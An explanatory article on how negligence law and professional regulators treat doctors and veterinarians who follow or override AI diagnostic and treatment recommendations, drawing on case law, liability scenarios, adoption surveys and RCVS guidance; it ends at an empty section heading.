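# Standards of care when clinicians rely on AI: deference, clinical judgement and compassion

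## What the standard of care is, and where AI output enters a consultation

The standard of care is the care that a competent clinician in the same field would give in the circumstances. Courts use it to decide whether a doctor or veterinarian was negligent, and licensing bodies use it to decide whether one is guilty of misconduct. Both professions now use software that proposes a diagnosis, finding, test or treatment for a particular patient. Such a proposal is an AI recommendation, and a decision to act against it is an override. Lawyers, regulators and clinicians disagree about how the standard should treat a clinician who follows a bad recommendation or overrides a good one, and about how much blame belongs with the companies and hospitals that supply the software. Some physicians and veterinary educators argue, more basically, that automated diagnosis cannot replace critical thinking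 and compassion.

### One radiograph, four outcomes

Suppose a terrier has limped on one front leg since it jumped off a sofa. The veterinarian feels along the leg, finds a sore spot above the wrist, takes two radiographs and sees no break in either. The practice's software, given the same images, marks a fine fracture line in the radius.

If she follows the software and it is right, the bone heals in a splint. If she follows it and it is wrong, the dog wears a splint for weeks for no reason, at the owner's expense, and perhaps gets pressure sores. If she overrides it and it is right, the dog goes home with painkillers, and the crack may open into a displaced break that needs surgery. If she overrides it and it is wrong, the sprain heals and nobody hears of the case again.

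Nobody can tell from the outcome alone how well she worked. She might have glanced at the mark on the screen and reached for the splint. That would be deference, which means accepting an AI recommendation without enough independent checking to notice if it is wrong. When the AI happens to be right, deference leads to the same result as careful agreement. She also had options besides following or overriding the AI, such as a third view, a repeat radiograph ten days later (when a healing fracture is easier to see) or a specialist's reading. If the case went to court, a lawyer would probably spend a good deal of time on those options.

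### What the owner has to prove

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. A plaintiff must show that the clinician owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm. The concept developed around doctors and lawyers, and US states began to extend it to veterinarians only in the middle of the twentieth century, as Vega recounts in *Detailed Discussion of Veterinarian Malpractice*. States still apply it to veterinarians unevenly. A Texas appeals court adopted the physicians' standard in full in 1996, while one in Washington held in 2008 that the state's medical malpractice act does not cover veterinarians.

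Duty is easy to prove because it begins when the veterinarian agrees to treat the animal. Plaintiffs most often fail to prove breach. They have to show what an ordinary veterinarian would have done in similar circumstances, which depends on the species and, in some states, the locality. Jurors do not know this, so both sides call expert witnesses. The standard and its breach are separate questions in theory, but according to Louisiana State University's law school, the same testimony usually proves both unless the parties dispute what the clinician did.

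In *Greenstein v Schwarzman Animal Med. Ctr. (AMC)*, New York City judge Eze (2026) dismissed a claim against an animal hospital because the dog's owner brought no expert. The owner said that the hospital had failed to diagnose her spaniel, and she wanted the $9,655 that another hospital had charged to operate on the dog within about two days. Eze held that the court could not tell without an expert whether the short delay had harmed the dog, and that it had heard no evidence of a departure from the standard of care. Plaintiffs can do without an expert only where the mistake is obvious to anyone, as when a veterinarian suspects that a dog has swallowed something and does not X-ray it, and missing a faint line on a radiograph is not obvious in that way.

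A claim can fail for lack of proven harm or causation even when the clinician was plainly wrong. In one Kentucky case that Vega describes, a veterinarian operated on the wrong knee, and the owner still lost because the only evidence was that that knee needed surgery too. The 2013 Ohio case *Cerimele v. Vanburen* is closer to the terrier's. A veterinarian failed to discover a dog's bone fracture, and the court held that the expert's testimony did not show that this failure had injured the dog. After a mistaken override, the terrier's owner would likewise need an expert to say that a splint on the first day would more likely than not have prevented the surgery.

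### Custom, reasonable care and Bolam

US courts have traditionally measured clinicians against custom, meaning what their branch of the profession ordinarily does, but that may be changing. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers whose summaries of the law many courts adopt, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. Section 5 sets the standard at "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" (quoted in Healthcare Perspectives Blog, *A new standard of care for medical liability*, 2025). Under this standard, courts consider custom without treating it as decisive (UNLV, *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*). States can adopt or ignore the change, and Aaron, Robertson and King expect many courts to keep relying on prevailing practice for now (*A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*,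 2025).

The difference could matter if most general practitioners ignore their AI software's fracture marks whenever they see no fracture themselves. Following that habit would be close to a full defence under a strict custom test, but a jury applying the restatement's approach could find the habit unreasonable.

Under the respectable minority rule, a clinician is not negligent for following a practice that a reputable minority of the profession accepts. Courts in Arizona, Florida and Washington have used that wording, but Pennsylvania's is stricter. In *Jones v. Chidester* (Papadakos, 1992), a surgeon's tourniquet had allegedly damaged a patient's nerve. The trial judge told the jury that support from a "reputable and respected" body of experts was enough, and the jury cleared the surgeon. The state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial, holding that the surgeon had to prove he had the support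 of a "considerable number" of respected professionals, though not a majority. A technique that only a handful of distinguished early adopters use might therefore be defensible in Florida but not in Pennsylvania.

This defence applies only where the profession accepts more than one method. The terrier's veterinarian could invoke it for resting a hairline fracture instead of splinting it, if enough of her colleagues do the same. It helps her much less if she missed a fracture that was visible on the X-ray, because that was not a choice between accepted methods.

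English judges start from the test in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A clinician who follows a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts as proper is not negligent, even if other professionals would have acted differently. *Invitation to treat* (Gatehouse Law, 2023) states the test for diagnosis as well as treatment. The House of Lords qualified the test in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). According to isurv's summary, a defendant with supporting experts can still be liable if the judge is not satisfied that their opinion is reasonable or responsible. Judges seldom reject expert opinion on this ground, but since *Bolitho* a defence expert has to give coherent reasons, and the fact that most clinicians would have trusted the software might not be a sufficient one.

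In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court applied the Bolam test to the choice of which treatments a doctor must mention. The court gave the example of a diagnosis with ten possible treatments. If the doctor judges four of them reasonable, and a responsible body of medical opinion supports her in ruling out the other six, she must tell the patient about the four but need not mention the six. By the same reasoning, a doctor whose software lists ten options would not have to read out all ten, although the court was not writing about AI.

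### Suits and licensing complaints

A plaintiff who wins a malpractice suit gets money. A complaint to a licensing body puts the clinician's right to practise at risk, and the body can in principle act on bad conduct that did no harm. A board could therefore ask the veterinarian who splinted the terrier after one glance at the screen to explain herself, even though she happened to be right and a court would not hold her liable.

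Physicians face both risks, and a lawsuit is a serious one because an injured patient can claim for pain, lost earnings and years of care. For veterinarians, a lawsuit is the smaller of the two risks. Vega notes that all 50 US states class animals as personal property, and an owner who wins can usually recover no more than the animal's market value, sometimes with the extra veterinary bills. That may be a large sum for a racehorse, but for an elderly mongrel it is almost nothing, far less than the cost of the lawyer and the expert. A Tennessee statute allows damages for an owner's emotional loss but exempts veterinary malpractice. A California jury awarded $39,000 for a dog in 2004 because of its special value to the owner, but Justia's *Veterinary Malpractice Law* describes awards beyond economic loss as rare.

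A complaint costs the owner very little, and most state boards now take complaints online. EquiManagement's *Veterinary License Defense* reported that the insurance arm of the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA) had seen a dramatic increase in licence-defence claims over five years. The insurer's own *10 Practical Tips for Minimizing Liability Risk in Veterinary Practice* (AVMA PLIT, 2026) describes both malpractice claims and board complaints as still rising. But the insurer also sells licence-defence cover, an extra on top of the ordinary malpractice policy (EquiManagement, *The Business of Practice*), and according to Vega it does not release figures on malpractice suits. The increase is plausible, but its size is unknown.

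Veterinary AI also reaches the clinic with fewer checks than AI for human patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require premarket approval for animal devices. It can act against a misbranded or adulterated product, but companies that make only animal devices do not have to register with it or report problems after sale. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices for human use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Most came through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. That is a modest requirement, and some software for human patients does not have to meet even that. In January 2026 the agency narrowed its oversight of decision-support tools, as Al-Faruque reported in *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices,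 CDS software* (2026).

Still, the terrier's software did not have to undergo the kind of review that some software for human patients receives. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence reviewed fracture-detection software for people in urgent care, and its *Artificial intelligence technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays in urgent care* restricts one product to research until better evidence exists. In the American Animal Hospital Association's *AI radiology tools in vet med*, veterinary radiologist Ryan Appleby says that image software is in effect a diagnostic test, and that without premarket approval veterinarians simply have to trust it. An expert witness could cite a false-positive rate for an established laboratory test, but accuracy figures by species, breed and abnormality do not exist for veterinary AI, according to the American Association of Veterinary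 State Boards' *Regulatory Considerations of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Medicine* (2025).

That leaves the licensing board, which oversees the veterinarians who use AI, as the main public check. The AAVSB compares AI to a scalpel because veterinary practice laws regulate what a veterinarian does with the instrument, not the instrument itself.

### What the software gives the clinician

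The terrier's veterinarian received an image finding. *Building a framework for responsible AI in veterinary medicine* cites John Craig, who runs a company that sells software for reviewing animal radiographs. He told Nolen that eight companies worldwide sell such software, and that its output ranges from a bare yes or no to a full narrative report. To produce a yes or no, the software usually computes a score for how closely the image resembles those its makers labelled as fractures, and displays "fracture" if the score is above a cut-off they chose. A veterinarian who sees only the word cannot tell a borderline score from a clear one. Craig's company marks each report "Ready for review" and requires the veterinarian to clear or edit it before it becomes final. This is called having a human in the loop, which means that a person reviews the output and takes responsibility for the decision.

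Risk scores show the clinician a number, such as the percentage chance that a hospital patient will develop sepsis. The clinician has to decide how high a score calls for action, which makes it harder to say what would count as overriding the tool. Chatbots respond to whatever the clinician types with a list of possible diagnoses, a treatment plan or a summary of recent research. A research summary is not an AI recommendation, because it isn't about a particular patient, but it can affect what the clinician does next.

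Scribe software transcribes the consultation and writes it up, and other tools draft discharge instructions. A scribe may not propose anything, but its mistakes go into the medical record, which expert witnesses and boards later read as evidence. The AAVSB warns that drafting software can carry over details from earlier patients. For example, an elderly diabetic dog might go home after a spay with instructions meant for a healthy young one.

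How many clinicians use each kind matters in law because a test based on custom depends on what colleagues do. David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, told Physicians Practice for *Tech at warp speed* (2026) that not using AI is not a breach until enough of a field has adopted it. He expects that to happen gradually, in some subspecialties before others.

The best recent figures for physicians come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which drew 1,692 US respondents in January and February. The association's headline is that over 80% use AI at work. That 81% includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offers, and 72% reported at least one actual use. Most of it is paperwork and reading:

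| Use in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts, visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

About 17% of physicians use AI to help with diagnosis, so the practice is far from customary across medicine, though the share could be very different in a field such as radiology. Asked to rank seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI, 31% of physicians put clear liability frameworks first.

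Veterinary figures vary more. Digitail's *The State of AI in Veterinary Medicine* (2026) reports that 83.7% of respondents used AI, up from 39.2% in 2024. The figure comes from an American Animal Hospital Association survey, conducted in July and August, of 1,730 veterinary professionals in the United States and Canada, including receptionists and managers. Digitail sells veterinary software. Another vendor, Instinct Science, found in 2026 that 48% of general practices used AI in some capacity, according to MyChesCo's *Instinct Science Surveys Show AI Adoption, Staffing Strains in Vet Care*. In Britain, the British Veterinary Association's *1 in 5 vets is already using artificial intelligence in daily work* (2025) put the figure at 21% of vets.

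The surveys also differ on what the tools are used for. In Digitail's results, clinical notes are by far the most common use, ahead of software that interprets images and samples. Among the British users, radiography was the most common use, at 44%, according to Improve International's report of the same survey, *1 in 5 vets is already using artificial intelligence in daily work*. The terrier's veterinarian would be a fairly typical AI user in Britain but a less typical one in North America.

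## What negligence law asks of a clinician who follows or rejects AI advice

Some lawyers argue that a clinician who gives the usual care is protected from liability whatever the software recommended. Others argue that once software is reliably better than clinicians at a task, ignoring it is negligent even if most of the profession ignores it too. Both accept the ordinary elements of malpractice, but they disagree about how much weight courts will give to customary practice and how soon AI will become part of it.

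### Oldrug and Newdrug

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law professors Price, Gerke and Cohen sorted the ways an AI recommendation can turn out into eight cases. They have since illustrated these cases with the example of a migraine patient.

The doctor's new patient has chronic migraines. The standard treatment is Oldrug, a triptan (a common type of migraine drug) with moderate, well-known side effects. Regulators have approved Newdrug for cancer patients but not for migraine. Observational studies suggest that Newdrug may reduce migraines dramatically, but it can have severe side effects, so the profession discourages prescribing it for migraine. The doctor enters the patient's details into the electronic health record, and an AI built into the record recommends one of the two drugs. In this simplified case, the doctor must choose one drug,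 and one heals the patient while the other injures her.

| Case | AI recommends | Right drug for this patient | Doctor's response | Drug prescribed | Patient | Is the doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oldrug | Oldrug | Follows | Oldrug | Healed | No: no injury |
| 2 | Oldrug | Oldrug | Overrides | Newdrug | Injured | Probably: not usual care |
| 3 | Oldrug | Newdrug | Follows | Oldrug | Injured | Probably not: usual care |
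| 4 | Oldrug | Newdrug | Overrides | Newdrug | Healed | No: no injury |
| 5 | Newdrug | Newdrug | Follows | Newdrug | Healed | No: no injury |
| 6 | Newdrug | Newdrug | Overrides | Oldrug | Injured | Probably not: usual care |
| 7 | Newdrug | Oldrug | Follows | Newdrug | Injured | Probably: not usual care |
| 8 | Newdrug | Oldrug | Overrides | Oldrug | Healed | No: no injury |

In cases 1, 4, 5 and 8 the patient recovers, so she has no injury to sue over. This is true even in cases 4 and 5, where the doctor prescribed a drug her profession advises against and happened to be right. A licensing board could still ask the doctor about that prescription.

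In cases 3 and 6 the doctor prescribes Oldrug and the patient suffers. The doctor is probably not liable, because a competent colleague would also have prescribed Oldrug. That result is uncomfortable in case 6, because the AI had given the right advice and the doctor overrode it.

In cases 2 and 7 the clinician prescribes Newdrug, it injures the patient, and she is probably liable. She followed the AI's recommendation in case 7, but that does not help her, because the recommendation was itself outside usual care.

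The columns about the AI don't affect the last column, which shows whether the doctor is liable. She is liable if she prescribed Newdrug and it did harm, and otherwise she is not.

This gives doctors an odd incentive. Suppose the AI is right nine times out of ten when it recommends Newdrug. Any patient would want the doctor to follow it. A doctor who does so for ten such patients heals nine and injures one, and is probably liable for that injury. Prescribing Oldrug to all ten would heal one and injure nine, probably without any liability. The legally safest way to use AI is therefore as "a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes", according to the 2019 article, quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*.

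A confirmatory tool can still help by reminding a tired doctor of the standard treatment and pulling up the guideline behind it. But a hospital has less reason to buy the software if doctors have a legal reason to ignore its most valuable suggestions, the ones that improve on usual care.

The table fits treatment better than diagnosis. The veterinarian with the limping terrier has no equivalent of Oldrug to choose. Usual care in her case is a competent reading of the radiographs, and if competent general practitioners would often miss such a faint line, then on this first view she is not liable for missing it too. The owner's lawyer will point out that the software had marked the exact spot. David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern, doubts that a plaintiff could use AI output to prove what a clinician should have known, because the AI would first have to be the standard of care (Medical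 Economics, *The new malpractice frontier*, 2025). That seems right but incomplete, because the standard is what a competent veterinarian would do in the circumstances, which here include a warning on her screen. A competent veterinarian would probably at least look at the spot again.

### Radios, eye tests and X-rays

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue for the second view in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019). They predict that once a machine-learning system is demonstrably better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis, existing malpractice law will require doctors to use it. By their fairly strict test, a system is better only if it reduces either false alarms or missed cases without increasing the other.

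In March 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in an Atlantic gale. The crews had not heard the storm warnings because their personal radios did not work. Only one coastal towing line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owners could say they had done what nearly everyone in the trade did. Judge Learned Hand rejected that defence in the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). He wrote that a decent receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

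Hand later put the idea into a formula, in a 1947 case about another barge. Skipping a precaution is negligent if its cost, B, is less than P × L, where P is the probability of an accident without the precaution and L is the loss the accident would cause. The cost of consulting an AI would often be well below P × L, because the clinic already has the images and the software can run anywhere. Froomkin and colleagues note that even though an MRI scanner costs up to $3 million, the cost per patient is low enough that failing to use one is malpractice in many cases.

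For decades courts exempted doctors from this reasoning and let them rely on custom. The major exception is the Supreme Court of Washington's *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling lost part of her sight to glaucoma, in which rising pressure inside the eye damages the optic nerve. Her ophthalmologists had measured the pressure too late, but they had followed the practice of their specialty, which did not routinely test patients under 40. The court still held them negligent, because the test was cheap and harmless and would have caught the disease in time. The state legislature later passed a statute on the standard of care, but in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) the same court held that reasonable prudence could still require more than the profession's standard.

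X-rays are a precedent for how a new technology becomes part of the standard of care. In 1910 a Washington court heard testimony that doctors used X-rays only "as a matter of extreme care", and it declined to treat the lack of one as negligence in itself. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough for a negligence case. By 1961, according to Froomkin and colleagues, courts clearly required X-rays in cases of injury. The automated defibrillator became standard in about ten years. The first articles on its clinical use appeared in the late 1970s, and a 1988 endorsement by an American Heart Association group made it the standard of care for first responders.

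Malpractice law has meanwhile come to rely less on medical custom. The law professor Philip Peters, whom Froomkin and colleagues quote, counted a dozen states in 2000 that had expressly stopped deferring to custom, and nine more that had reworded their standard to refer to a reasonable physician. By 2009 almost half the states had a reasonable-care standard. The American Law Institute's 2024 restatement likewise makes custom relevant but not decisive. It also lets evidence-based medicine help define reasonable care, as epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025) notes.

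That would matter most in case 6. Under a strict custom test, the migraine patient who got Oldrug has to show that most doctors would have followed the AI. Under the restatement, she might win by citing good trials of the software and a guideline recommending it, even if most doctors were not yet following its advice. The restatement could also help the doctor in case 7, who could cite the same trials to defend a prescription that was not yet customary. Both arguments depend on a state's courts adopting the restatement.

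Gerke, who co-wrote the eight cases, has also said that AI "could eventually redefine the standard of care". She added, in remarks published by Physicians Practice in May 2026, that following AI advice already seems to lower a doctor's risk of liability. Her evidence was a study of potential jurors, not a court ruling. The study was apparently the experiment in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). Her second remark also concerns only doctors who follow the AI. It gives some support to a defence in case 7 and very little to liability in case 6.

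### From using a tool to obeying it

The precedents support the second view less than they first appear to. Froomkin and colleagues concede that no other court directly followed *Helling v. Carey*. Even in Washington, Justice Utter, who agreed with the result in *Helling*, was uneasy about morally blaming doctors who had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He would have limited the stricter duty to simple, harmless tests with definitive results, for diseases that doctors can stop if they find them early.

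Few AI recommendations are definitive in that sense. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) gives the example of a routine mammogram. Suppose 1,000 women without symptoms have one, and ten of them have breast cancer. A test that detects 90% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 9% of healthy women will flag nine of the ten and about 89 healthy women, so only about one flagged woman in eleven has cancer. Another scan would be a sensible response to the flag, but chemotherapy would be indefensible. Deciding how to respond to such a flag is nearly all judgement, unlike the pressure test in *Helling*, where the majority stressed that "there is no judgment factor involved".

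A bigger difficulty is that both famous cases concern people who did not use a device. The tug crews had no forecast and the ophthalmologists had no pressure reading, whereas the doctor in case 6 consulted the AI and then disagreed with it. If a tug captain had heard the storm warning and sailed on, a court would have asked whether that was reasonable seamanship given the warning, his cargo and the distance to shelter. It would not have held that captains must follow every storm warning.

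So *Hooper* and *Helling* support a duty to consult reliable AI much better than they support a duty to follow it. Hand's formula suggests a duty between the two, because a credible warning raises P, the probability of harm, and so makes it harder to justify skipping a cheap check. For the terrier, that check is a third view or a repeat radiograph ten days later. A veterinarian who overrides the fracture mark and does neither could well lose on this reasoning, even if nobody thinks she had to apply a splint.

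Courts can also adopt a technology too early. Electronic fetal monitoring tracks a baby's heartbeat during labour, and initial studies suggested it would halve intellectual disability, cerebral palsy and deaths during labour. Froomkin and colleagues report that later studies undermined those predictions, but the malpractice verdicts continued. Doctors now use the monitors in about 85% of US births. If courts required an AI tool because of promising early trials, doctors might have trouble dropping it after worse results came in.

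### The two cases that could change

If AI becomes part of the standard of care, two outcomes in the table change. A doctor who follows a bad recommendation for Newdrug gains a defence (case 7), and a doctor who overrides a good one becomes liable (case 6).

HealthExec quotes the 2019 article's prediction that relying on AI will excuse a departure from usual care well before courts punish anyone for rejecting it. This is probably right, partly because of the respectable minority rule. The doctor in case 7 needs only to show that a reputable minority of her profession now follows such recommendations, while the patient in case 6 has the much harder task of showing that no reputable minority still prescribes Oldrug against the AI's advice. Following the AI and rejecting it could easily both be defensible for years.

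Doctors who prescribe Newdrug before a respectable minority of the profession does are exposed to negligence claims, because they cannot defend themselves by pointing to peers who do the same. But that minority cannot form unless some doctors prescribe the drug first.

Regulatory clearance, endorsement by a professional body and common use would each help to show that a court should treat a particular AI tool as part of the standard of care. Clearance is the weakest evidence of the three because it makes using the tool lawful but does not oblige anyone to use it. It also covers only the purpose for which the regulator cleared the device. Simon warns in Physicians Practice that doctors take on risk when they use a device outside its specifications. According to Medical Economics, some insurers have introduced policy riders that often limit cover to FDA-approved uses, although The Doctors Company,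 a large malpractice insurer, had no AI exclusion as of October 2025.

A specialty guideline is stronger evidence, as the defibrillator shows. Common use is probably the strongest, because expert witnesses testify about what competent colleagues do, but few US physicians use AI for diagnosis yet. The 18 American and European surgeons in focus groups run by Gerke's team did not regard AI as part of the current standard, though many expected it to become so. If the standard changes one subspecialty at a time, as Simon expects, a court could decide that stroke specialists must use software to read brain scans while family doctors remain free to ignore a chatbot's list of diagnoses.

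Veterinarians have less information for judging their software, which needs no clearance and comes without detailed accuracy figures. A plaintiff would therefore need a professional guideline or proof of common use to show that the terrier's veterinarian should have trusted the software's fracture mark over her own reading.

Court decisions have so far offered little guidance. In October 2025 Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of The Doctors Company, told Medical Economics that there had been no documented US malpractice case in which AI was central to the claim. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cites a September 2026 article by Sokol reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the English health service, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, had also received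 referrals about doctors' misuse of AI. These claims and referrals are only allegations, and many malpractice claims settle before a judge rules on the standard of care. For now, both the eight-case table and the prediction of a duty to use AI are forecasts from general principles.

### What an English court might ask

Berz gives the most specific test for when doctors would have a duty to follow AI. She writes about English law and software that finds patterns in medical data, not chatbots. She argues that doctors in England have no general duty to follow AI recommendations, even from a system more accurate than the average doctor. One of her reasons is that a patient claiming negligence would have to show that the AI was better than their own doctor in their own case, not just better than the average doctor, and makers rarely publish the figures needed to determine this.

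She would recognise a duty only under three conditions. The tool must be lawful to use and suitable for the patient. A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) must have endorsed it, or doctors must generally accept it as reliable for that purpose. And the doctor must be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the tool produced its recommendation. For example, the software might list the features behind a cancer score, such as the size and growth rate of a lump, and warn when the patient is unlike the people in its training data.

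Even if all three conditions hold, an override is not automatically negligent, but the doctor has to explain it. Berz would accept a good reason, such as evidence that the tool is biased or does not suit the doctor's patients. She would not accept "mere unease or anecdotal dissatisfaction". This follows how English courts already treat clinical guidelines. In *Price v Cwm Taf University Health Board* (2019), the High Court said that departing from them calls for an explanation.

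Under *Bolitho*, English judges can also find that a common practice falls below the required standard of care, as the Washington court did. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), where the court was prepared to reject a decision not to refer a patient for available tests. The chance of serious harm was small, but the harm was grave enough to make the decision illogical. A doctor who ignored an endorsed tool's warning of a brain bleed would face a similar argument.

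Her rules also apply to a doctor who follows the AI. Following a NICE-endorsed tool is reasonable on its face, but not if the doctor uses it beyond its intended scope or nobody has tested it on the patient's group. Nor is it reasonable if the software's explanation contradicts its conclusion, for instance because the highlighted part of a scan is unrelated to the suspected disease. If the stakes are high and the tool gives no reason, the doctor may have to confirm the result by conventional means.

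Two American lawyers, Osburn and Botkin, similarly think that courts and juries are unlikely to accept an "AI told me so" defence, especially from a doctor who exercised no independent judgement (*How artificial intelligence could redefine the responsible practice of medicine*, Physicians Practice, 2026). If they are right, the defence in case 7 will be available only to doctors who can show that they thought about the recommendation before following it.

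Records would then matter a good deal. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), the court viewed a worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to make the noise measurements the law required. Berz suggests a court could treat a claimant's evidence the same way if the defendant kept no record of what the AI recommended or how the doctor weighed it. A note such as "AI marks fracture, no tenderness at that site, repeat film in ten days" might be stronger evidence than an expert's reconstruction three years later.

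### How long the respectable minority rule would protect an override

The respectable minority rule is the main reason to think doctors will stay free to override AI. As long as enough reputable doctors keep prescribing Oldrug, another doctor can prescribe it too.

Froomkin and colleagues argue in a footnote that this rule would generally not protect doctors who are simply unwilling to adopt a demonstrably better technique. It applies where the medical literature or expert opinion is still divided over which method is better. On that reading, the rule protects the doctor in case 6 only while the evidence for the AI is in dispute.

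That is plausible, but "demonstrably better" will be hard to establish. Developers update their software, hospitals buy new scanners and patient populations change, so a trial of last year's version may be weak evidence about this year's. A defendant should be able to find an honest expert who says so. For treatment decisions like the one about Newdrug, the rule will probably protect clinicians who override the AI for quite a long time.

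The respectable minority rule does much less for diagnosis, which is where AI is most likely to be clearly better than doctors and is the focus of Froomkin and colleagues' argument. A doctor who reads a scan without AI because a respectable minority still does so might be able to use the rule. A doctor who looked at the spot the AI marked, saw nothing and sent the patient home would have to defend her reading on its merits, because she was not choosing between accepted methods.

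### If doctors had to defer

Froomkin and colleagues expect the law to require AI, but they fear that the requirement would then destroy the skill doctors need to check the AI.

The process would begin with fear of liability. Once a system is known to be more accurate than doctors, a doctor who overrides it and turns out to be wrong will struggle to defend her decision in court, and insurers will discourage doctors from overriding it. Aviation offers a loose precedent. According to one law review article, a court may infer negligence from the fact that a pilot switched from autopilot to manual control in a crisis.

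Hospitals would then save money by employing fewer diagnostic specialists. Each remaining specialist would review more cases, until she could do little more than catch absurd errors. Students would choose other fields, and teaching posts would disappear. This is deskilling, in which clinicians lose an ability because they rely on a tool to exercise it for them. Here it would affect a whole specialty as well as individual doctors. The 2019 article offers this as a prediction without measurements, and experiments are needed to find out whether AI already weakens clinicians' skills.

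The loss of expertise could eventually damage the AI as well. If somebody invents a sharper scanner, a radiologist could recognise a familiar tumour on the new images with little trouble, but a system trained on the old ones may need new examples labelled by experts. If hardly any experts are left, nobody can label them. The system's mistakes would also become harder to spot. A surgeon who operates and finds no tumour discovers a false alarm at once, but a missed cancer may take years to appear. If AI also chose the treatments, nearly all new data would come from patients treated on its advice, and doctors might never find out that a different treatment works better.

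Even after AI becomes the standard of care, the authors say, a doctor who follows a plainly ludicrous diagnosis would be negligent. A doctor should refuse, for example, to give a pregnant woman thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, if software suggests it for mild nausea. But this leaves an awkward gap in the rule. A doctor can catch such errors only if she has kept up her training, and she needs more skill to catch subtler ones, yet the pressure to defer gives her fewer chances to practise.

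The respectable minority rule might slow the process by letting some doctors keep practising the old way. But it would not stop the process, partly because the rule is weak in diagnosis and partly because hospitals would still want to save on salaries.

Froomkin and colleagues consider several changes to the law. One would establish that not using AI is never malpractice, but patients would then lose the benefit of better diagnoses. A narrower exemption would require doctors to consult the AI but hold them liable for overriding it only if the override was grossly negligent. Doctors would then be free to disagree with the AI, but they might do so too often, and patients would suffer when doctors overrode correct advice.

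Froomkin and colleagues prefer to define the standard of care as AI plus meaningful review by a human doctor. Under that standard, a plaintiff could not win merely by showing that the doctor overrode the AI, but the doctor would still have to show that her decision was appropriate on the facts. Some evidence suggests that patients would benefit from keeping both. Berz cites a 2025 study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85% of the doctors, but groups that combined doctors and AI did better still, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. Written cases are easier to handle than patients, and the advantage of combining doctors and AI could disappear as AI improves. Froomkin and colleagues would keep the doctor even then, to maintain the skills and data that later patients will need.

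Their proposal would be expensive, as they admit, because hospitals would have to pay for both the software and the specialist. It also depends heavily on how "meaningful" is defined. A radiologist who clicks "agree" four hundred times a day is, in some sense, reviewing the AI's output. Their proposal would leave the courts to decide, case by case, how much more the law should require.

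## The view that the clinician must decide and answer for the decision

Most professional bodies have decided, without waiting for the courts, that AI may advise but the clinician makes the decision and answers for it. The British Veterinary Association (BVA) argues for this rule in its policy position of December 2025. It reasons that if a professional is "someone willing to accept liability for their expertise", then whoever carries the liability should make the decision. Otherwise people would take the blame for decisions they did not make, which the BVA lists among the ethical dangers of AI.

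The bodies disagree more about what a clinician has to do before a decision counts as her own, and about how much of that she has to write down or tell the client.

### The Royal College's advice to British vets

The Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons (RCVS) keeps the register of British vets and can remove them from it. According to the RCVS's *Standards and Advice* (2026), its Standards Committee began considering AI in October 2025 and agreed its advice the following April. The committee explained how the existing Code of Professional Conduct, which does not mention AI, applies to it, because it did not want to burden vets with new duties or hold back innovation.

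The central rule in the RCVS's *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in practice* is that vets should not "wholly delegate" clinical decisions to an AI tool. A human must always be in the loop and take responsibility. The word "wholly" makes the rule easy to satisfy. The veterinarian with the limping terrier, who only glanced at the screen before reaching for the splint, could say that she had not wholly delegated the decision.

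The college's demand for scrutiny rules out that kind of deference. The college tells vets to examine AI output as critically as they would clinical research, asking whether the source is reliable and the dataset sound, what the limitations and assumptions are, and whether the output makes sense. The terrier's veterinarian can answer the last question by looking at the bone again. The other questions are about how a company built and tested its software, and she would need to have asked them before the practice bought it.

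The vet must also be competent to judge the AI's answer. The Code requires vets to stay within their area of competence and to delegate tasks only to people who can do them. With AI, this means the user must know enough to enter the right prompts and recognise a poor response. A practice could presumably let a trained receptionist run its scribe software, but it should not have the receptionist use a chatbot to diagnose a dog.

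Vets have to check AI-written records by hand and correct them at the time. If a chatbot suggested fifteen possible diagnoses, the vet should record only the relevant ones. This helps the next vet who reads the file. It also protects the first vet, who might otherwise have to explain to a lawyer why she didn't test for one of the others.

The college asks vets to be open about how AI processes clients' data, mainly to comply with data protection law, but it does not tell them to get an owner's consent whenever AI helps with a diagnosis. It also expects vets to ask about a tool's scope, training and data storage before they adopt it. If neither the vet nor the supplier can answer, the vet should consider whether using the tool is compatible with the Code.

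### How the other bodies compare

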